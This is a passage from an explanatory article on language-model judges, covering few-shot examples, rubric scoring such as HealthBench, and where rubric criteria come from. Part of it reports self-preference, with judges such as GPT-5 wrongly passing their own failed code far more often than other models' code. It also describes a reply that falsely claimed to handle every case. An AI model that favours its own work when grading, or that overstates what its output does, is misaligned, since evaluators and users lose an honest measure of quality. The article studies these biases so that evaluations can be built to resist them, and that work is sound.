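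With the reference answer, three judges had kappas of 0.68 to 0.75 against the majority of practitioners when they gave bare verdicts, and 0.52 to 0.59 with the examples and critique. Bare verdicts without the reference answer fell in between, at 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers did not compare the fourth prompt with practitioners, but it was also less accurate than the bare verdict when judges graded the experts' own answers. Verdicts were also less repeatable with the examples and critique. Across four judges, all three runs agreed on an average of 84% of criteria, compared with 93% without them.

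The examples and the critique always appeared together, so either could have caused the drop. The result is still a reason not to add both by default, especially when the criterion is already specific.

### When most of the examples say yes

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the mix of verdicts in a judge's examples changes the verdicts it gives, using video question answering rather than chat. One model answered questions about short clips, and a small text-only judge, Llama 3.1 8B, compared each answer with a reference and returned yes or no. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two people graded the same answers, and another model settled their disagreements.

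| Yes and no among the examples | NExT-QA: share accepted | NExT-QA: wrongly accepted | NExT-QA: wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA: share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | – | – | 63.5% |

With three yeses among the examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 points higher than people's, but with three noes it stayed within 2 points of theirs. The researchers therefore call the bias directional, because in this range the examples could push the judge's rate well above people's but not well below it.

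The yes-heavy examples did not increase the judge's error rate. On NExT-QA, it made 73 errors with them and between 63 and 82 with the other sets. But false acceptances and false rejections no longer canceled out, so the video model's measured accuracy would have been about 30 points too high. A developer who checked only percentage agreement would have missed this.

Graded examples can shift a judge toward yes or no, and shifts of equal size can change different numbers of verdicts. Let m be the judge's margin in favor of yes without the examples, and let b be the shift they cause, so the judge accepts an answer when m + b > 0. A positive b flips narrow rejections to acceptances, and a negative b does the reverse. If 30 of 100 answers have m just below zero and 3 have m just above it, a shift toward yes changes 30 verdicts, while an equal shift toward no changes only 3.

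Ahmad and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the general leniency of language-model judges. In their account, the judge already leans toward yes, so yes-heavy examples add to that lean and no-heavy examples must first overcome it. This is plausible, but they did not record the margins needed to test it. It also fits their results imperfectly, because the judge showed little sign of leniency with balanced examples, accepting about as many answers as people did.

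The experiment tested only one judge and one yes-heavy set, which also had a different mix of question types. A set weighted more heavily toward noes might still lower the acceptance rate, and the pattern may differ for scores from 1 to 10 or for pairwise choices. But balancing the examples takes almost no effort, and developers who pick good replies as examples will end up with a yes-heavy set without meaning to. Balance does not make individual verdicts reliable, though. The judge's kappa with the human raters ranged from 0.17 to 0.36 across the experiment, compared with 0.69 between the two humans.

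### Choosing the examples

The simplest method is to draw a few graded replies at random and use them for every case. Small random sets are often lopsided. If half of the available replies are passes, a draw of four contains three or more passes about 31% of the time. A balanced draw avoids this by taking the same number of examples for each verdict.

Even after balancing, results depend on which examples are drawn, because some are more informative than others. When Ahmad and colleagues used a single example, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the example. The model answering the questions also saw that example, so the judge accounts for only part of the spread. Ahmad and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with at least four draws and reporting the average and the variation.

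A program can instead fetch the graded examples most similar to each new case. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) describes the usual method, which converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the graded texts whose numbers are closest to those of the new case. Similar examples can show the judge where one grade ends and the next begins for cases like the new one. But similar cases often have the same grade, so the chosen examples can be unbalanced across grades, a problem that a balanced draw avoids.

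Evidence is mixed on whether similar examples work better than random ones, and it comes from labeling texts, not grading chatbot replies. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026), similar examples beat random ones in all twelve comparisons and consistently beat balanced random ones on two of three datasets. Part of the advantage on political manifestos came from examples taken from the same manifesto as the passage being labeled. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), where models had to identify subjective sentences, random examples did better than similar ones for two models and equally well for a third. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.76 with random examples and 0.70 with similar ones.

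The most similar example is another reply to the same request. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) cite research on judging search results that recommends using many examples from the same query, but they consider this impractical for a large collection of queries. A developer could provide such examples for a fixed set of questions like MT-Bench, but not for whatever users ask next.

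Who graded the examples also matters. When practitioners rated how realistic the *L2-Bench* tasks were and how adequate their criteria were, stable differences in harshness between raters accounted for 27% to 33% of the variance. If one example comes from a harsh rater and the next from a lenient one, the better reply may have a 3 and the worse one a 4. Taking all examples from the same rater gives the judge a consistent scale, but that scale will reflect the rater's own harshness or leniency.

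### When examples are worth their cost

Graded examples add cost because people have to grade them and the judge model has to process them on every call. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight scores cost 5.0 times as much as the baseline. Adding an example raised the cost to 5.6 times the baseline and improved accuracy by 0.2 points, whereas adding the one-line criterion raised it to 5.3 times and improved accuracy by 2.1 points.

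So a developer should probably name the relevant quality in the prompt first, and add graded examples if the judge still misplaces the score levels. Examples seem most promising when a team uses a label in its own way, as the nurse did with "not medical", and a definition doesn't convey that meaning. They should matter less for ranking chatbots, because a judge that is equally harsh on all of them doesn't change their order.

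Either way, the developer needs a second set of human grades that never appears in the prompt. Running the judge on this set with and without the examples shows whether they help. Comparing the judge's average score or acceptance rate with people's is also useful alongside kappa, because examples graded mostly "yes" can distort the average or rate while leaving kappa much the same.

### Whose taste the examples carry

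Graded examples usually come from a pool of raters, often with their scores averaged. Suppose ten people grade a terse but correct reply. Six like brevity and give it a 5, and four want more detail and give it a 2. The example goes into the prompt with a score of 3.8, which is 1.2 points too low for the first group and 1.8 too high for the second. More examples from the same pool would help the judge predict the average, but the prompt would still not specify which kind of user the judge is grading for.

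A judge can match a group's average ratings fairly well and still predict individual readers' ratings poorly. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a few-shot judge built from 97 stories with average human ratings for five qualities, such as empathy and engagement. The judge's prompt includes representative examples from a fifth of the stories, which were grouped by score. On the remaining stories, the judge's scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.644.

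They then gave the judge 60 new pairs, each with one story from a reasoning model and one from a model without that training. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of them. Seven other readers preferred it 55.2% of the time overall, with individual rates from 37% to 80%.

The averaged examples may not be the main reason for this gap. The new stories came from stronger models and were closer to each other in quality than the old ones, and the judge tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences. But even a judge that matched the readers' average perfectly would have been wrong about readers whose scores were far from that average.

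To make a judge grade as one particular user would, a developer would need replies that user had graded, and most users have graded few or none. Examples based on real users' satisfaction ratings come closer to that user's judgments than examples from hired annotators, but if the ratings come from many users, they still reflect the group rather than the individual.

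## Rubric judges: turning written criteria into a score

A rubric replaces a broad quality such as helpfulness with a written description of what to look for. One criterion in HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, gives a reply 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Two judges have much less room to disagree over whether a reply about a cold contains that statement than over whether the reply is helpful. Someone still has to choose the criteria, set their point values and decide how to combine the verdicts, and any of these choices can change which chatbot scores highest.

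### Score levels and lists of criteria

Some rubrics describe what each score means, and the judge picks the score whose description best fits the reply. A rubric for clarity might define a 2 as a reply that leaves technical terms unexplained and a 4 as one that explains most of them. Prometheus, which Kim and colleagues released in 2023, was an early judge model trained to follow such rubrics. The developer supplies a criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5, and the model returns written feedback and a score.

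Other rubrics are lists of criteria. The judge gives a verdict on each one, and an ordinary program combines the verdicts into a score. The separate verdicts show where a reply fell short. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade the AI-written overviews at the top of Google's search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% of those for completeness, so their main weakness was what they left out.

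Criteria can also have levels. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source program that runs rubric judges on yes/no criteria, ordered levels, and unordered categories such as "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right". The paper borrows three rules for writing criteria from educational testing. Each criterion should cover one thing, because a judge has no good answer to "accurate and well written" when a reply is only one of the two. It should also describe something observable, so "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" is better than "demonstrates excellent research". And it should fit the quality the developer wants to measure, so a criterion for helpfulness should ask whether the reply gets the task done, not whether it is long or formal.

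Detailed level descriptions slow down an ordinary judge, because it rereads all of them for every reply. In *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026), a Qwen3-8B judge took 32 milliseconds per verdict when each of five levels had a 10-token description and 516 milliseconds when each had 3,000 tokens. The paper's own model converts each description into a list of numbers once and reuses that list, which kept the time near 28 milliseconds.

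### Yes/no verdicts and graded ones

Judges match people less often when they have more labels to choose from. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5-72B graded students' short science answers. It matched the human grade 76% of the time with two labels, correct and incorrect (κ = 0.51), and 57% of the time with five (κ = 0.34). Kappa corrects for chance agreement and it fell too, so the drop isn't only because lucky matches are rarer with five labels. However, the five labels included "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they weren't steps on a scale, and the judge often gave irrelevant answers partial credit.

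CHARM-100, a set of 100 short chatbot conversations that Rao and Callison-Burch built, combines several kinds of criteria in one rubric. Some replies are deliberately good in one way and bad in another, such as factually wrong but naturally written. Gemini 3 Flash graded them as follows:

| Criterion | Kind | Exact match | Within one level | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Yes/no | 87.0% | – | 0.642 |
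| Response length | Three categories | 81.0% | – | 0.552 |
| Naturalness | Four levels | 58.0% | 93.0% | 0.719 |
| Satisfaction | Four levels | 42.0% | 85.0% | 0.648 |
| Specificity | Four levels | 39.5% | 86.4% | 0.549 |
| Helpfulness | Four levels | 38.0% | 85.0% | 0.625 |

The kappas for the four-level criteria give partial credit for near misses, so they aren't comparable with the first two.

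Most of the near misses were ratings that were too high. The judge rated 31 of the 34 "moderately helpful" replies "very helpful", and all 21 "moderately specific" replies "very specific". It identified 14 of the 20 replies that were too brief but only 2 of the 14 that were too long, which fits the bias toward longer replies that judges show without a rubric. Its total scores were 0.17 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but they ranked the replies well (a correlation of 0.81). This judge would therefore be more useful for comparing chatbots than for deciding whether a reply passes a fixed threshold.

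A language model wrote both the conversations and the reference labels, so these figures don't measure agreement with people. A second round of labeling on 50 of the conversations matched the first with an average kappa of 0.69. On factual accuracy, response length and specificity, the judge matched the reference labels about as well as the second round did. On the other three criteria, its kappa was roughly 0.15 lower.

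The results also don't prove that yes/no criteria are generally more reliable, since the set contains only one. A yes/no criterion seems better when there is a real threshold, such as whether a reply names an emergency number. Naturalness comes in degrees, which a yes/no verdict would lose.

The choice of judge model mattered more than the settings. In a separate comparison on 80 of the conversations, the average kappa was 0.679 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.462 for GPT-5.4-nano and about zero for Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the graded examples from the prompt changed exact agreement by less than 3 points for each model. A clear rubric evidently isn't enough when the judge model is too weak to apply it.

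### How HealthBench turns verdicts into a score

HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations, each with its own list of criteria written by physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for faults. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, the median list had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described content to avoid.

The judge, GPT-4.1 in the original setup, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then

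score = Σ zⱼwⱼ / Σ max(wⱼ, 0)

where wⱼ is the number of points for criterion j, and zⱼ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The top adds up the points for every criterion met, including negative ones. The bottom adds up only the positive points, so a reply that earns all of them and commits none of the listed faults scores 1.

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examine a reply from their own company's medical assistant. The user had given clotting factor to a hemophilia patient with a severe joint bleed, but the patient's blood pressure was still dropping and the swelling was getting worse. The assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, without giving a dose, and did not tell the user to call for help.

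| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The total is −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If the reply had given a specific dose, it would have scored 5/25 = 0.20. If it had instead included a call for help near the end, it would have avoided the penalty but not earned the 10 points, and scored 7/25 = 0.28. With the call for help in the first sentence, it would have scored 17/25 = 0.68. The points reflect a medical judgment that getting help quickly matters far more than stating the dose.

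Published descriptions of the rule differ on how to treat a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero for each reply, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) leaves it negative. A chatbot with two replies scoring 0.60 and −0.12 would average 0.30 under the first rule and 0.24 under the second. The later HealthBench Professional limits only the final average to the reporting range, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and also adjusts scores for reply length.

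Negative criteria can confuse a judge because meeting one means that something is wrong. HealthBench's prompt therefore instructs the judge to report whether the reply meets the criterion, not whether the reply is good, and gives examples. If the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the reply is concise, the correct verdict is "false". The prompt omits the points each criterion is worth, so the judge can't adjust its verdicts to reach a total that seems fair.

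### How well the HealthBench judge matches physicians

To check the judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 yes/no grades from physicians on 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) defines in two steps. For the verdict "met", let TP be the number of cases that both the judge and the physician mark as met, FP those that only the judge does, and FN those that only the physician does. Then

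F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It matters here because physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of their grades. A judge that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro-F1 of about 0.44.

GPT-4.1 originally scored 0.709. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the test on 3,000 randomly chosen cases, it scored 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians measured against each other. GPT-4.1 therefore applies these criteria much as a second physician would.

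That is a modest standard, because physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 30.0% of cases about asking the user for missing information. The test also covered only 34 criteria, which many conversations share. In Agnoli and colleagues' sample, 85% of the criteria each applied to only one conversation. The judge may do better on such criteria, since many name a specific fact, or worse, since some require specialized knowledge.

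### One call per criterion or one for the whole list

A developer can ask about each criterion in a separate call or give the judge the whole list in one call. Separate calls cost more because each one includes the whole conversation again. Suppose the instructions, conversation and reply take up 1,000 tokens and there are 12 criteria of 40 tokens each. Separate calls use 12 × 1,040 = 12,480 input tokens, and a single call uses 1,480. Providers often charge less for text that repeats from one call to the next, which reduces the difference in cost.

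The total cost of judging each criterion in a separate call can still be small. Rao and Callison-Burch graded three AI research assistants on 65 questions with 931 criteria in all. Each judge needed 2,793 calls, which cost $111.58 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $18.48 with Gemini 3 Flash.

The main argument for judging each criterion in a separate call is that one verdict can influence another. A judge that has just written that a reply is factually wrong may go on to call it vague and unnatural too. Separate calls prevent this, but a general impression of the reply can still affect every verdict, so Autorubric's prompt also tells the judge to ignore overall quality.

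But some criteria only make sense together. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Gemini 3 Flash on college chemistry exams, where one criterion gave two points for fully explaining a relationship and another gave one point for partially explaining it. On the partial criterion, the judge agreed with the human graders on 15.6% of 32 answers (κ = −0.385), usually because it gave credit where they had not. The graders probably treated the two criteria as alternatives, so that a full explanation earned no credit on the partial one. The partial criterion doesn't state this rule, so a judge that sees it alone may also give credit for a full explanation, which includes a partial one. Giving the judge both criteria in one call, or adding "but not fully" to the second, would probably help.

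The evidence is less clear on which method agrees better with people. Rao and Callison-Burch used only separate calls, so their results can't be used to compare the two. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried both methods on instructions that a program can check, and found that judges favored their own replies slightly more with separate calls. They suggest that a narrow question makes a failure easier to explain away. Separate calls are still a sensible default when a few criteria account for most of the points, but a developer with a long list of criteria should try both methods on a sample that people have graded.

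### Self-preference under a rubric

On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether judges unfairly favored their own replies. Pombal and colleagues avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can verify. They used IFEval, which has instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench, where each criterion is whether a piece of code passes a particular test. Twelve models wrote replies, and each judged the replies of all twelve.

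The researchers measured how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the reply had failed it. They divided this rate for the judge's own replies by its average rate for unrelated models' replies. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at about 20. It wrongly passed its own code on 128 of 337 failed tests (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. The effect was smaller on IFEval, where most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5 and only two were clearly above 1.

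GPT-5 also wrote the best code, so its mistakes may have been harder to spot. The researchers checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, on tests that both had failed. GPT-5's ratio was still between 5 and 12. Subtle mistakes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 was favoring itself in the ordinary sense, because a model may misread a problem in the same way when it writes the code and when it grades it.

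Some evidence suggests that recognition plays a part. The researchers asked nine open models whether they had written each reply. On LiveCodeBench, the overall ratio was 1.88 for the models' own replies that they recognized and 0.72 for those they did not.

HealthBench has no program that can check the judges' verdicts, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five large judges as the reference. Six of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, led by GPT-5 at 1.54, and four had ratios clearly below 1. After correcting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. GPT-5 would have come first anyway, because it was 8 points ahead of the next model by the reference verdicts. But only 2 points separated Qwen3-235B from Gemma 3 27B, so a bias of this size could easily reorder similar models.

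Self-preference was worst on criteria about a few medical themes. When a judge scored its own reply, its odds of wrongly favoring that reply rose by an additional factor of 6.5 if the criterion concerned fitting the language to the user's expertise, about 2.2 if it concerned emergency referrals, and 2.1 if it concerned global health. The 6.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.1 to 38. Negative criteria had a consistent but much smaller effect, a factor of 1.08. In the hemophilia example, the 10-point penalty for not directing the user to emergency help is a negative criterion about emergency referral, so a developer should not leave that verdict to the model that wrote the reply.

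Using several judges can reduce the bias. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different companies cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from noise. The vote can't remove all of the bias because judges share some errors. On criteria that every model had failed, the judges' verdicts agreed more than chance would predict, which means they wrongly passed some of the same replies.

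A panel can also be worse than its best member. On CHARM-100, Gemini 3 Flash alone matched 60.4% of the labels, while a three-model panel that included the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B matched 57.1%.

Rubrics reduce self-preference compared with pairwise grading, where the judge compares its own reply with another model's. They were not clearly better than asking the judge for a single score.

### Agreement on criteria and the quality of the reply

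HealthBench's comparison with physicians tests whether the judge applies a criterion correctly, not whether replies with more points are better. To test that, researchers would have to ask people to compare whole replies without seeing the rubric, then check whether those people preferred the higher-scoring replies. A judge could match physicians on every criterion and still fail this test if the rubric left out something important or gave it too few points.

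Agnoli and colleagues' results show one such omission. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations in Google's overviews. Yet overviews with better-supported statements did not earn more points for accuracy and completeness. The criteria mostly describe what an answer should contain, so an overview can earn points for a correct statement even if it links to a page that doesn't support it. That lack of support would matter to a reader who wants to check the advice.

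A rubric's overall score can also hide a serious fault that the rubric covers. Rao and Callison-Burch had Llama 3.1 8B write peer reviews of ten scientific papers and graded the reviews on ten yes/no criteria. They then had another model rewrite Llama's instructions to address the criteria it had failed. Llama's average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 it earned with expert-written instructions. But it still made up details in 40% to 60% of its reviews. The rubric penalized this, but the other criteria outweighed the penalty. An editor would probably reject a review with invented details, however well it met the other criteria.

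People may not agree on the right weights either. Cao and colleagues' raters agreed far more often on the individual qualities of replies than on which reply was better overall, and any fixed set of points favors some readers' preferences over others'.

High agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee reliable totals. If a judge is right on 90% of criteria and its errors are independent, it judges all 12 criteria in a rubric correctly for only 28% of replies. In the test of AI research assistants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria. They ranked the three systems in the same order overall, but agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 individual questions.

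Agreement can also be high just because nearly every reply gets the same verdict. For one chemistry criterion, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 93.1% of answers with a kappa of 0, since almost all the students had met it. Paramasivam and Rajkumar found a similar problem with legal answers, where lawyers had counted particular kinds of error. On a four-level scale from no errors to many, RubriX was within one level of the lawyers' verdict 96.4% of the time. But when ranking answers to the same task, no judge had an average correlation with the lawyers above 0.07.

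## Where the criteria come from: people, models and generic lists

A developer can take a rubric's criteria from a fixed generic list, experts who write criteria for each request, the judge itself, or data on which replies people preferred. These four sources produce the same rubric for everyone who makes a given request. Criteria can also come from one user's history, in which case the rubric can differ between users.

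Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, describe a user who asked for generic Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, another kind of database, in "all the cases". No reply can realistically do that. The four sources give very different criteria for this request:

| Source | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Generic list | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail |
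| Experts | Admits that covering all cases is unrealistic; says which queries the code supports and which it leaves out; implements the supported part |
| The judge itself | Uses a particular library; follows a particular design pattern; covers all cases |
| Preference data | Code runs without errors; uses the language the user asked for; follows the instruction without straying to other topics |

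The generic list comes from the MT-Bench prompt. The last row shows entries that suit a coding request, taken from the bank of learned criteria in *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026).

One reply offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained why a complete converter was unrealistic and offered code for a limited set of queries. The expert criteria favor the honest reply, but the judge's own criteria led it to pick the one with the false claim. The generic list could support either choice, and none of the learned criteria shown here concerns feasibility.

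Generic criteria often fail to separate two replies. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared HealthBench's physician-written criteria for each request with five broad qualities, such as completeness and communication quality. Judges picked the better reply more often with the physicians' criteria. With the broad ones, they often passed both replies, which produced ties. The test was easy, though, because the worse reply came from a model following criteria for unrelated requests.

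### The gap between self-written and human-written rubrics

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how much the source of a rubric affects a judge's accuracy. They took 1,147 pairs of replies from existing datasets in which people had chosen the better reply, and kept only pairs that were difficult in at least one way. In some pairs, the request had several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse reply was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, better formatted or more confident in tone, or the reasoning contained mistakes that didn't show in the final answer.

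Annotators then wrote two to ten yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the replies. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge picked the better reply with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself from the request, and with the human-written rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
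| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Without a rubric, two judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because so many of the worse replies looked better. Every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with its own. The gap was especially large on safety requests, where Gemini 3 Flash was right 25.3% of the time with its own criteria and 91.3% with human ones. The human rubrics specified when a chatbot should refuse, which the models often left out of theirs.

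Self-written rubrics helped much less, and perhaps not at all. When Sun and colleagues reran the test with their own prompts, five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with self-written ones. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% without a rubric, far above its 40.2% in the original test, so the baseline depends heavily on the prompt. Human-written rubrics still had an advantage. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, accuracy was 59.0% with self-written rubrics and 83.1% with human-written ones.

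There is little sign that the gap has narrowed since these tests, although the models in them are no longer the strongest available. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% without any.

### Why more computation did not close the gap

Zhang and colleagues gave the judges more chances to find good criteria, but this didn't raise their scores. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 rubrics per request and 46.8% when it sampled 32. Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57% throughout. Having the models revise their rubrics also made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% after one round of revision and 58.2% after another.

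Using more human criteria raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria per request to 85.3% with up to eight. Even two human criteria helped far more than any number of rubrics the judges wrote themselves, which suggests that the judges could apply good criteria but not come up with them.

The researchers also matched generated criteria to human ones. Five methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. The researchers call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is a bit harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if no annotator wrote it. But unmatched criteria dilute the score. One method produced an average of 15 criteria per request, about 11 of which matched no human criterion. If the judge just counts the criteria each reply meets, a reply can miss the essential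 requirement and still win by meeting more of the unmatched ones.

Judges still made errors when they used human-written rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that one reply failed this requirement, then chose that reply anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, both replies met every criterion, so the judge broke the tie with a criterion of its own. Some of the remaining errors may be cases where people would reasonably disagree.

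### Borrowing criteria from similar requests

Dhole and Agichtein's method, RubricRAG, gives the model examples of expert rubrics before it writes a new one. A search program finds earlier requests similar to the current request, and the prompt includes them with their physician-written rubrics. On HealthBench, the model was Qwen3-14B and its prompt included 20 such examples.

One user wrote that they were in labor at a small rural health post with no surgery unit and asked what to do about complications. Under the physicians' rubric, a response gains points for advising the user to work with the staff to arrange transport and for naming specific complications, such as cord prolapse. It loses 10 points for recommending maneuvers that a person in labor can't perform on themselves. Without examples, Qwen3-14B wrote vaguer criteria, such as acknowledging uncertainty where appropriate. With retrieved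 examples, it added criteria about preparing for transport and a penalty for ignoring the post's limited resources.

The rubric written without examples also had a more basic problem, which was that it penalized some good behavior. Five of its criteria rewarded good content with a total of 17 points. The other five also described good behavior, such as not downplaying the urgency, but had negative values totaling −17. Under HealthBench's rule, a reply that meets a criterion receives its points, so a flawless reply would score (17 − 17)/17 = 0. Mistakes like this probably explain why physician-written replies averaged −0.035 under these rubrics, compared with 0.366 under the physicians' own.

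Dhole and Agichtein then checked whether replies that scored well under a generated rubric also scored well under the physicians' rubric:

| How the model wrote the rubric | Rank correlation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| Random examples | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Retrieved examples, with reasoning | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Retrieved examples, without reasoning | 0.545 | 0.408 |

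Random examples were enough to correct the average score, so much of the model's problem was not knowing how such rubrics work. Using examples from similar requests instead added only 0.029 to the correlation when reasoning was on in both cases, and switching reasoning off added more. RubricRAG also tends to repeat criteria. In the labor example, it rewarded advice to transfer and separately penalized leaving that advice out, so one omission counts twice. RubricRAG narrows the gap, but even its best correlation is moderate.

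### Learning criteria from people's choices

Sun and colleagues argue that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good replies in general, whereas a judge needs criteria that separate two similar replies. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, therefore starts with pairs of replies in which people preferred one, in this case 36,591 pairs from the public dataset HelpSteer3. For each pair, a model proposes criteria that the preferred reply meets better than the other. A program then merges duplicates to form a bank, which ended up with 1,024 criteria.

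A small network then learns which criteria suit which requests. For replies A and B, the method computes

F = Σ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is how relevant criterion i is to the request, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's comparison of the two replies on it. If only A meets the criterion, z starts at 1. If only B does, it starts at −1, and if both or neither do, at 0. The judge also says which reply is better on that criterion, which adds 0.25 for A or subtracts 0.25 for B. A positive F means that A wins.

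Suppose the combined weight αw is 0.2 for "follows the instruction" and 0.6 for "has a clear structure". Only A follows the instruction, so z is 1.25. Both replies have a clear structure, but B's is better, so z is −0.25. Then F = 0.2 × 1.25 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.10, and A narrowly wins.

Training runs for three rounds. After each of the first two, the method finds pairs it got wrong or barely got right, generates further plausible but worse replies to those requests, and extracts new criteria from them. When grading, it uses the six highest-weighted criteria for the request.

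With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, this reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, close to the 83.1% with human-written rubrics. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the selected criteria were weighted equally. Four other judges using the same bank scored between 77.4% and 82.4%.

But the learned criteria and the human rubric led to different verdicts on 26.8% of pairs, and each was right on about half of those. When a user asked for a polite email saying they had no partners yet, the learned criteria correctly favored a short reply, while the human rubric favored a longer one that added unrequested topics. When another user asked for a polished self-introduction, the learned criteria, which did not cover whether a reply had done the task, wrongly favored a neat list of suggestions over the rewritten text.

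The method may also not have learned what individual requests need. HelpSteer3 supplied the training data and is also one of RubricBench's sources. The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the remaining ones may still reflect similar raters' habits. The method reached 81.5% accuracy with a single criterion per request. Coding requests make up about a quarter of RubricBench, but criteria about code accounted for only 32 of 45,693 selections. The bank may therefore mostly contain general preferences, such as a dislike of padding, which would work well on a test with so many padded replies.

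Results on more ordinary pairs fit this reading. Across three other benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b averaged 87.2% with the learned criteria and 87.0% with no rubric. Self-written rubrics lowered its average to 78.5%.

A third approach needs neither expert rubrics nor human choices. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft five rubrics and tests them on sample replies from a stronger and a weaker chatbot. If the stronger chatbot's replies meet a criterion 80% of the time and the weaker one's 33% of the time, the criterion's "edge" is the difference, 0.47. The method keeps the draft with the highest average edge, adds missing criteria, and removes any with an edge below −0.10. The final rubrics' rankings of replies matched those of expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's did, though the comparison did not include RubricRAG or Support Vector Rubrics.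 The approach assumes that the stronger chatbot usually writes the better reply, so it could discard a good criterion on which stronger chatbots do worse.

### When judges agree with each other but not with people

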